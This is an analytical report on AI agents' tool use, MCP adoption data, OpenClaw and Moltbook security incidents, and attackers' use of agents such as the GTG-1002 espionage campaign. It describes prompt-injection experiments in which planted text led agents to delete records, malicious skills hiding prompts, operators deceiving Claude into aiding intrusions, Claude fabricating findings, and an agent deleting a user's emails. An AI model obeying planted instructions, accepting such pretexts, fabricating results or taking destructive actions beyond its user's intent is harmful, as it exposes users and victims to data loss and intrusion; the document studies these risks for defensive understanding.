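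The model then sorted the tools by what they do directly. Perception tools read or look things up, reasoning tools plan or calculate, and action tools make changes. People with machine-learning degrees labelled samples without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. The model also judged whether each server was narrow-purpose, such as one that connects only to a ticket seller, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser or a whole computer. Agreement on this was lower, at 72 per cent.

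To rate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The model chose one of 12 broad fields, then a narrower group within it, then a single task. O\*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Stein counts occupations that score above 75 as high-stakes.

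The score therefore depends on the occupation a tool supports rather than on what the tool does. A tool that shows a financial manager last month's balance can count as high-stakes, while one that deletes a live database can count as medium-stakes because it helps a systems administrator. Stein points out that most tools in high-stakes occupations support the less risky tasks in those occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

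Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on npm and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software. These counts covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers.

### More action, mostly in software

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21 to 71 per cent. The paper uses the 27 per cent starting figure throughout, but the institute's blog post gives 24 per cent and differs slightly on several other numbers, probably because it draws on an earlier version of the data.

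General-purpose servers grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of those downloads involved action tools. Stein attributes most of the later growth in action tools to servers that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Software and IT accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, and most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations. Finance was the exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field.

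The mix of tools changed much less than the volume. Monthly downloads grew roughly 175-fold, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the action share a little more than doubled over the whole period. If downloads tracked use, most of the growth in exposure would come from agents using all kinds of tools more.

But downloads are a poor measure of use because they count installations. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every night and reinstalls the same server adds 30 downloads a month, even if it never calls the server's tools. A bookkeeper who connects her accounting program through a chatbot's built-in menu adds none, even if her agent uses the connection all day. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. On Smithery, which counts uses and includes remote servers, IT tools made up about 80 per cent rather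 than 90.

The action share may not reflect how agents use tools, because npm and PyPI record only downloads of whole servers. The study therefore assumes that every installation uses every tool on the server once, so a server with two search tools and eight editing tools counts as 80 per cent action even if agents only search with it. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so the rise from 27 to 65 per cent comes from developers installing different servers, not from servers gaining new tools.

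A few servers can change the totals, since 13 servers accounted for 79 per cent of npm downloads. Stein mentions Microsoft's browser-automation server among the popular ones. Much of the shift towards action may therefore come from coding agents that open a browser to check whether a web page works.

Data on public servers also leave out the servers companies build for themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones, and that business staff are heavy users. An internal server that connects an agent to a firm's payroll would not appear on GitHub or npm. Agents probably get most of their access to a firm's own records through such servers, so the 90 per cent figure for software is likely too high for agents as a whole.

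*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers 1.33 million tools from 17 marketplaces. It puts only 15 per cent of the tools it could classify under software development, followed by infrastructure at 11.3 per cent and business at 11 per cent, whereas Stein put 67 per cent of published tools under IT. Most of this difference probably comes from the categories. Tang and colleagues use 18 fields and separate infrastructure, data, web and artificial intelligence from software development, while Stein's single IT field includes much of this. Their total is also larger than Stein's, mainly because they searched more places, including several large Chinese marketplaces. Neither difference is evidence that agents moved out of software between February and October.

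Public tools are more useful as an early sign of what agents will be able to do. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added calendar tools to its own chatbot four months later, and OpenAI did so eight months later.

### Why most actions can still be undone

The rise in action tools is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only about 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, because most of the changes these tools make are easy to reverse. For example, when an agent uses an action tool to edit a file in a software project, the programmer can restore the old version in seconds.

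The measurements also count different things.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Action tools, by downloads (February 2026) | 65% |
| Action tools, among all tools published | 36% |
| Tools that could do something hard to undo, in an audit of 1,519 tools | 21% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible, in Anthropic's data | 0.8% |

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audits every tool in 40 code repositories. It counts a tool as destructive if at least one possible call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models labelled 319 of the 1,519 tools destructive, though human checkers thought some of those, perhaps an eighth, were harmless.

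About a fifth of the available tools could do something permanent, but fewer than 1% of calls did. The same tool can be used for harmless or permanent actions. A browser tool that clicks a button may open a menu or confirm an order, and a command line can list files or erase them. As general-purpose tools spread, it therefore becomes harder to tell from the type of tool what agents are doing with it.

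Anthropic's 0.8 per cent is also a single measurement, so it can't show whether the share of irreversible calls is rising. Even if the share is steady, the number of these calls rises as use grows. The published data support a shift towards action, but it remains unknown whether agents are also moving towards irreversible actions.

### Whether a person has to confirm

A destructive tool is much less dangerous if a person must approve its use first. Under the MCP standard, a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the standard doesn't specify which software should request approval. The user's application can request it before passing on the call. The server can also send the user a question, but only if the application can display it.

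Yao and colleagues found that tool servers and the applications that connect to them often rely on each other to ask for human approval. They estimate that 90 per cent of destructive tools on public servers have no confirmation step of their own (95 per cent interval 82 to 95). According to its instructions, one server for mapping software skips its own check "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yet of 41 popular open-source applications and kits for building agents, 32 had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications among the 41, the call would have gone through without enforced human approval in 60.7 per cent of pairs. Adding seven commercial products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5 per cent.

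These figures count combinations of software and give a little-used application as much weight as a popular one, so they don't mean that half of all deletions go unapproved. Companies can also change the defaults. But a firm that builds its own agent from one of these kits starts with no approval step and has to add one.

The researchers also tested whether agents follow hidden instructions. They asked agents to list notes and delete one, and planted text in the list telling the agent to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of the five low-cost models did so in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Some tools required the model to set a "confirm" option before deleting anything, and the models often set it even when the planted text did not mention it. In Anthropic's own tests, prompt injection almost never succeeded against its latest models, so a firm that uses a cheap model for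 routine work may face a much higher risk than those tests suggest.

If every application asked before using any tool not declared harmless, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4 per cent. But the share of cases in which applications make people confirm a non-destructive tool would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. Claude Code's users already approve nearly every prompt, so the extra prompts would protect people less than the 5.4 per cent figure suggests.

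### Tools that can pay

Payments are the clearest case of a high-consequence action that is spreading. Stein counted 47 MCP servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. (The blog gives a count of 46, rising to more than 1,200 by January 2026.) Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a transfer.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold while the number of published tools grew about 36-fold, so payments do not seem to have become a larger part of what agents can do. The count may also include servers that cannot make payments. Stein describes them in one place as servers that can execute payments and in another as servers with "any tools for payments", and the scale behind the count has separate levels for showing an invoice, creating a payment link and moving the money.

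The sums agents pay look small. The best-documented channel is x402, a system built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay for something as part of a web request. *Who's actually paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of roughly 26 cents. Monthly volume fell from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million by May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

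Even these totals may overstate the business. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cites an analyst who cut one 30-day total from $24 million to $1.6 million by removing wash trades, in which someone pays themselves to inflate the figures. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it has little reason to understate the figure. TRM Labs also questions how many of the payments come from agents, since ordinary automated programs can use x402 too.

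So payment tools multiplied while the money moving through the most visible channel shrank. CryptoSlate partly blames wallets, which still require a person to approve payments that an agent proposes. These payments also show that an irreversible action need not be serious. A 26-cent transfer can't be recalled, but even a million mistaken ones would cost $260,000, less than a large company's agent could lose in a single wrong payment.

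Agents that pay through a bank or a card company leave no public record of this kind, and official statistics are out of date. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75 per cent of UK financial firms reported using AI. Just over half of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses findings published that year, pending a new survey, and describes payments by agents as an emerging use.

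Regulators are preparing for faster change than these numbers show. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England staff's blog, describes buying and paying by agents as "developing rapidly". In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, doubted that people could realistically oversee everything agents do, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. However, Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that her most immediate worry about financial stability was what agents can do in a cyberattack. A bank can face such an attack before it lets any agent make payments.

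### Production systems and health records

Agents may already be closer to high-consequence actions in computing than in finance. Stein rates systems administration as medium-stakes, but banks, hospitals and government offices depend on the computers that administrators run. Defra, the UK environment department, warns in its *Comprehensive Analysis of AWS Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tools for UK Government* that tools connecting agents to Amazon's cloud have direct access to live infrastructure.

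In local development, the MCP server usually runs on a programmer's laptop and uses the programmer's login to the cloud. The server does not check who is sending it requests, because it is designed to treat anyone using the laptop as trusted. If an attacker takes over the laptop or gains control of the agent's instructions, the agent can do whatever the programmer could. Defra adds that such installations are hard for a department to audit. In a count like Stein's, an agent that shut down a public service this way would be classed as using a software tool.

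Healthcare is at an earlier stage in the public data, with about 1 per cent of the servers in the March study and less than 1 per cent of downloads. Some high-stakes tools exist, including ones for managing medication, but hospitals are more likely to connect agents to patient records through private systems than through public servers.

The distinction between reading and acting is also a poor guide to risk for health records. Stein cites a case in which an agent's mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Unlike a deleted record, which a hospital can restore from a backup, a leaked record can't be made private again. Permission to read can therefore be as dangerous as permission to write, since an agent with only perception tools could do lasting harm if its answers reach the wrong person.

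### What each view of timing predicts

Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption predicts that agents will take on irreversible work late, and that firms will keep people in charge of it longest where mistakes do the most damage. The data on payments and health fit this fairly well. Developers have built tools that let agents make payments, but little observable money moves through them, and most of the medical tools on offer stop short of making clinical decisions. The account would be hard to defend if hospitals and banks began to let agents prescribe or pay unattended on a large scale while reliability was still improving as slowly as Rabanser and colleagues found.

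If the heaviest users determine when the risks arrive, averages such as Anthropic's 0.8 per cent are a poor guide. A few thousand people who give agents a command line and a cloud login could take most of the dangerous actions, while everyone else uses agents for tasks such as editing documents. The spread of general-purpose tools and of tools for live infrastructure makes this plausible, but neither download counts nor Anthropic's average can show whether the irreversible calls come from a few accounts. On this view, public tool counts should also become less informative. Agents helped to write 62 per cent of new servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025, and Stein expects counting public tools to stop working as a method if agents start building their own as needed.

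If agentic risks arrive first at AI developers, the most consequential actions won't appear in any count of public tools. At OpenAI and Anthropic, an agent's riskiest permissions are those over the computers that train new models and the software that monitors other agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by running code, so someone watching MCP downloads in early July would have seen nothing unusual.

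## OpenClaw and Moltbook in early 2026

Most data on agent use come from firms and from the customers of large AI developers. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, spread largely outside both groups. In the last week of January 2026, thousands of people set it up on their own machines, without an employer deciding whether they should. It is therefore a good test of how quickly agents with broad permissions can spread.

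People run OpenClaw themselves, on a home computer or a rented server. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how it works. A program called the gateway stays on in the background, connects the agent to messaging apps and runs its tools. Text files called skills give the agent new abilities. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes it every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, so it can act without being asked. The agent can read files and run commands on the machine, and use the email and calendar accounts its owner connects. If the bookkeeper installed it on her office computer, it could read the firm's email overnight without the firm's knowledge.

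The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw a few days later, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

### Counting exposed instances

The early growth figures come from security companies that scan the internet. They call a copy of OpenClaw exposed if anyone on the internet can reach its control page. This is different from exposure in the sense of how much agents do. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for reaching it from elsewhere. Some owners put it on the open internet instead.

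Censys saw the number of exposed OpenClaw instances rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. That is about 4.4 doublings (log₂ 21.6), or roughly one every day and a half. By comparison, the share of American firms using AI took eight months to rise by about a fifth. But OpenClaw started from almost nothing, and 21,639 instances are few compared with the 1.6 million people who used Codex a month later.

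Other companies scanned in February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, counted over 30,000. Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported more than 135,000 on 12 February, well above figures published earlier that day.

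| Date (2026) | Counted by | Exposed instances | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages titled with either of the two older names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Instances seen over 13 days |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | First 24 hours of scanning |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Continued scanning |
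| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Live instances, identified by how the application responds |

These numbers do not form a single series. Censys' January search would have missed any instance whose page already carried the name OpenClaw. New installations alone cannot have tripled the count within hours, so the jump on 12 February probably came mostly from wider scanning. longform.social reports the March figure as a fall of about 53 per cent from February's peak, but the two figures come from companies with different methods. Censys' own two counts suggest that exposed instances instead nearly tripled in two months. If those two counts are comparable, the doubling time had lengthened from a day and a half to more than five weeks.

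Most of the exposed instances that Censys identified still required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could do anything. A scan also cannot show what the owner has connected. An instance might control a mailbox and a command line, or it might be an empty experiment on a rented server. Some instances may also share an owner, since SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

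The counts also leave out everyone who kept the default setting, probably most users, so they are a poor measure of how many people ran OpenClaw. An instance that scans can't find may still be vulnerable.

### Security flaws and malicious add-ons

One flaw let attackers take over even agents that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on. If the owner clicked a link the attacker had prepared, the link stole the agent's login token and gave the attacker full control. Techzine reports that the developers fixed this and two other serious flaws on 29 January, but that most of the instances researchers had identified were still running older versions. Each OpenClaw owner had to install the fix, whereas a company that hosts an agent can update it for every customer at once.

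Estimates of the share of exposed instances that were vulnerable differ widely. SecurityScorecard's post gives 35.4 per cent, while Infosecurity Magazine, citing the same company, gives 63 per cent. The company updated its data every 15 minutes and tracked several kinds of flaw, which may explain the difference.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 549 exposed instances correlated with earlier breach activity, and presents this as a sign that attackers were already at work. The correlation may only mean that those addresses had been breached before their owners installed OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's post treats abuse mainly as a future risk. The company's head of threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, thought it "pretty safe to say that somebody will try to make a botnet", a network of hijacked computers.

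Skills gave attackers another route. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent follows, so a malicious one does not need to break into anything. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated a demonstration in which a researcher hid a malicious prompt in a skill. An agent that ran the skill would let the attacker run any code on its owner's computer. The researcher also exploited weaknesses in the software behind the skill's listing to make it look trustworthy, and the skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. Because the demonstration relied on false signs of popularity, that figure does not show that 4,000 machines were compromised. Koi, a security company, counted 341 malicious skills that were not demonstrations, in a report listed by DShield, a site for network defenders.

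OpenClaw agents could cause harm without an attacker. One reportedly deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. It had permission to manage her inbox, so it did not have to bypass any technical barrier. This is a single case, and people can often recover deleted mail. But someone who works on AI safety presumably knew that agents make mistakes, so it is harder to blame such accidents on ignorance.

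The risk also depends on whose data such an agent can reach. SecurityScorecard warns that OpenClaw can be a problem for organisations that have never approved it, because employees, developers and suppliers try or adopt tools without formal review. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, but the warning weakens the slow-adoption view's assumption that organisations are protected from agents' mistakes until they adopt them. A hospital that has decided against agents is still exposed if a member of staff connects a private one to a work account. A survey of the hospital's managers about AI would probably miss that agent.

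### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook opened on 28 January as a discussion site for agents, modelled on Reddit. OpenClaw owners could install it as a skill, and their agents then visited the site on a schedule to post and reply to one another. Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all of its code.

Three days later, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser (*Hacking Moltbook*). This kind of key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may see which rows. Moltbook's database had none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything. The data included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

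Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished fixing it by 01:00, less than three hours later, after several attempts. After the first fix, outsiders could no longer read the sensitive tables but could still edit any post, which Wiz proved by changing one. Wiz does not report that criminals used the flaw, but another researcher had found it independently.

The tokens gave control of Moltbook accounts but not access to the owners' computers. The ability to edit posts was potentially more serious, because an attacker could have used edited posts for prompt injection against any agent that read them.

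Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a similar dependence in the site's ordinary operation. Every 30 minutes, an agent with the Moltbook skill fetched a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and followed them step by step. When Moltbook redesigned that file in early March, the number of posts per day halved. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had almost no effect until it became an explicit step in the file. Moltbook used the file to manage a discussion site, and Wiz did not report being able to alter it. But anyone who took over the server could, within half an hour, have sent the same instruction to thousands of agents with access to private files.

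Hostile posts were also common enough for agents to meet them regularly. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. It labelled 18.28 per cent harmful, but most of those were merely manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs admits may catch too much. The better figure is the 1.48 per cent, or 3,378 posts, that contained explicit attacks or scams, such as attempts to steal passwords or to get agents to install untrusted skills. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed these by hand. If an agent read 50 posts a day at random, the chance that it met at least one attack would be

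1 − (1 − 0.0148)⁵⁰ ≈ 53 per cent

The study counts attacks and does not measure how many succeeded.

### Registered agents, active agents and people

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found that its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Registration was free, and Wiz also found that anyone could create millions of accounts with a simple loop, so the agent count is weak evidence of a mass movement.

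That average is probably misleading, because it suggests that each owner ran many agents. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, links 2,328 agents to the founder, who created many of them for maintenance and testing. The next largest owner had four. If no other owner in Wiz's database had more than four, the 17,000 owners had at most about 70,000 agents, less than 5 per cent of the 1.5 million. The rest were probably registrations that nobody had claimed.

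Later studies counted active agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) combined three separate Moltbook datasets, which together hold about 92 per cent of the posts the site had counted by early June.

| What was counted | Number | Period (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | To 31 January | Wiz |
| Accounts that posted | 39,500 | 28 January to 13 February | *When Agents Talk* |
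| Agents seen on the site | 120,852 | 27 January to 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Agents that posted or commented | 181,585 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |
| Agents that ran on a regular schedule | 30,076 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |

Even by mid-June, the number of agents that had ever written anything was about 12 per cent of the number registered in January, and only about 2 per cent ran regularly. For their survey, Lai and colleagues found 1,595 agents that had been active in at least four different weeks, including at least one of the last twelve.

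Most agents soon went quiet. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments by 9 March, 92.7 per cent had been inactive for the previous two days. Two days is a short window, and an agent that posts every weekend could be counted as inactive, but Lai and colleagues also found, using data from a longer period, that few agents stayed active.

It is much harder to establish how much of the activity was the agents' own. Wiz showed that a person could post as an agent with a simple web request. An owner could also tell an agent what to write, in which case the agent wrote the post but did not act independently. The press worldwide covered apparent declarations of consciousness and hostility to humanity, so whether the agents acted independently matters to anyone who treats Moltbook as an early case of lost oversight.

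Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to tell autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals unless its owner steps in. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours but scores about 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

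However, irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents also had irregular timing, and drew the opposite conclusion. The busiest agent took 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. No person could act that fast, so its irregularity came from a script that worked in bursts. A scheduled agent could also look irregular because Moltbook had changed its instruction file.

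Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown after the leak, when every agent needed a new login. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and explains that agents with regular timing had to wait until their owners noticed. But the paper also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart. It explains that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. The wording of posts and the owners' profiles also showed no link to timing, so the 54.8 per cent figure is little more than a guess.

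Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners. All had configured their agents themselves and supplied guidance or source material, though in very different amounts. Eight worked in technology. The sample is small, and the researchers chose owners whose agents had been active for weeks, so it is unlikely to include people who ran spam accounts.

Those accounts could produce much of the site's activity. According to Li, four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of all comments in the site's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Moltbook's total activity therefore reflects a few scripts more than how much freedom thousands of owners gave their agents. Some of the posts that alarmed the public probably did come from agents acting alone, but no published method can reliably identify them.

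### OpenClaw by late 2026

Public attention to OpenClaw faded, but the software survived. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an automatic summary of a sceptical blog post, gives a plausible but second-hand explanation. Steinberger left for OpenAI, and a foundation took over the project. Companies banned the tool over its security problems. Hobbyists found it expensive to run an agent that calls a paid model around the clock, often for jobs a simple script could do. Cost may have slowed OpenClaw's spread as much as caution did.

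Version 2.0 followed in September and changed installation, plugins and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Newer versions run the agent inside an isolated container, and approval queues are available, according to ClawBeat's summary. The October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups, and the project's documentation now has pages on user roles and storing passwords. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) links to a November interview with the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, about winning over large companies.

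As the project spread from individuals to firms, it gained many of the controls that firms expect. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent built similar always-on agents into their own products, according to ClawBeat's summary. Building agents into products probably makes flaws quicker to fix, because the provider can update every agent itself. It also makes agents available to people who would never have set up a server.

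### A warning, or a reassurance

The case may show that adoption can outpace security within days. The number of exposed instances grew about twentyfold in under a week, and Moltbook leaked its entire database within four days of opening. Turner pointed out that exposure usually falls after the first scan for a flaw, as owners install the fix, but OpenClaw's exposure kept rising because new users arrived faster than owners installed the fix. Official warnings also came late. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned about flaws that the developers had already fixed.

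The other reading is that tens of thousands of people ran a poorly secured agent with extensive permissions, and little documented harm followed. The best-known episodes are a leak that researchers reported before anyone was known to have exploited it, a malicious skill that a researcher wrote as a demonstration, and the deletion of one person's emails. If agents with broad access were as dangerous as the scans suggested, one might have expected many reports of emptied accounts by the summer.

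How reassuring that is depends on what share of incidents becomes public. If one break-in in a hundred does, three hundred break-ins would produce three known cases on average, with about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of none. The true share could easily be lower. A home user has no security team, and a password stolen in February may be misused in June with no visible connection to OpenClaw. Even OpenAI, with full records of its own agents, took months to find some of its incidents. A short list of known victims therefore makes a catastrophe unlikely, but there could still have been hundreds of smaller losses.

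Many of the owners Lai and colleagues interviewed worked in technology and joined out of curiosity. If they were typical, early users may also have been more likely than most people to keep the agent away from their savings. Attackers had little time to adapt, too. Ten million less technical people granting the same permissions would be a much more attractive target.

The evidence that adoption was fast is stronger than the evidence that it did little harm. The scanning companies disagree about totals, but each found tens of thousands of instances within weeks. The claim of little harm is based on incidents that few people were in a position to notice. This favours the view that a small group of users can create serious exposure to agentic risks long before ordinary firms do.

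The case also fits part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They distinguish between making a product available and people continuing to use it, and most of Moltbook's agents had stopped posting within weeks. Falling use lowers the risk of accidents, because an idle agent doesn't delete anything, but it reduces the risk from attackers less. If an owner loses interest but leaves OpenClaw running, the agent still has working passwords and a command line, and the owner no longer installs the updates that would protect it.

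## Whether attackers adopt agents faster than legitimate organisations

OpenClaw spread among people who could install it without anyone's permission. Criminals and spies do not need permission either, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use a new AI capability without the slow changes a hospital or bank has to make. If attackers adopt agents sooner, misuse could become serious while most firms are still running trials. But attackers face obstacles that firms do not, and most of the evidence comes from attackers whom AI developers caught.

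### Why attackers might move faster or slower

A firm that wants an agent to make payments has to satisfy its security staff, its auditors and perhaps a regulator. A fraudster needs none of these approvals and can use a much less reliable agent.

The slow progress on reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured should hold firms back more than criminals, because criminals can profit from agents that usually fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's agent handles 95 per cent of invoices correctly and saves €5 each time, but each mistake costs €200 to fix. The firm loses an average of about €5 per invoice (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 200 = −5.25). If a criminal's agent breaks into only 5 per cent of the companies it tries, at €50 an attempt, and each success brings in €5,000, the criminal still earns an average of €200 per attempt (0.05 × 5,000 − 50).

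Other people bear most of the consequences of an attacker's mistakes. When an attack damages a system, the victim repairs it, and victims sometimes pay for the agent too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's key to a paid AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A political hacker ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. Malicious OpenClaw skills use the victim's own agent.

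Not every attacker can tolerate failure, though. A spy who hopes to stay inside a ministry's network for years loses a great deal if an agent's mistake sets off an alarm. Error-prone agents therefore suit mass extortion better than espionage.

Attackers may adopt agents more slowly because the companies that own the most capable models can ban them, and because their existing methods still work. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and it found no sign that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Nearly a year later, Anthropic reported that none of the cyber operations it described depended on a technique new to defenders.

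Criminals who can already buy working passwords may have little need for an agent to break in, but agents also do the work that follows, such as searching the victim's systems and sorting the stolen data. Making that work cheaper makes more victims worth attacking. In the example above, an attempt costs €50 and succeeds one time in 20, so a victim has to yield at least €1,000 to cover the cost. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to €5, €100 is enough, and small firms that were not worth a skilled criminal's time would become targets.

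Someone still has to choose the victims, notice when the agent is wrong and turn stolen data into money. This should keep beginners out, but the evidence that it does is weak. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the account's risk score, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28²). However, a Claude model graded the skill, and the score measures how dangerous an account looked to Anthropic, not whether its attacks succeeded.

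### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

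Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the major steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to keep. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At peak times the agents made several requests a second, faster than a person could type them.

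The operators had convinced Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests, which worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. By then the group was inside several networks, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams, which banning Claude accounts could not undo.

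Outside researchers were sceptical, partly because Anthropic published little they could check. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their own networks for an intruder. He rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic's September 2026 report includes these traces for several cases.

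The more serious doubt is about how much the agents did alone. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the agents' independence and played down the human part. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so its estimate leaves out much of the human work, such as building the attack software, planning offline and whatever the other teams did afterwards. The agents' share of the whole operation was therefore probably below 80 per cent. Anthropic also sells Claude, which may give it a reason to exaggerate what Claude can do, though few companies would choose to advertise that spies use their product.

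*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises another objection, that a few successes among dozens of attempts hardly show a dangerous new capability. But the success rate matters less than it seems, because getting into five of 30 organisations may be enough for a spy agency if it takes little staff time. The same article reports that some researchers thought the agents available at the time could not carry out such an attack at all. That view has been hard to defend since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

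During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down and required people who could recognise a real result.

### Adviser, tool and operator

The threat reports since then describe AI as an adviser that answers questions, a tool that makes malicious code or other things for people to use, or an operator that carries out much of the attack itself.

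Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that attackers still use language models mostly as everyone else does, to research and to solve technical problems. Six months earlier, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" because some malware was calling AI models while it ran. The two reports are compatible, since a few groups of attackers can be well ahead of the rest.

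Of the 832 banned accounts, 69 per cent used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mainly malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Since 80 per cent had used Claude Code, most of these attackers had an agent but used it roughly as a programmer would.

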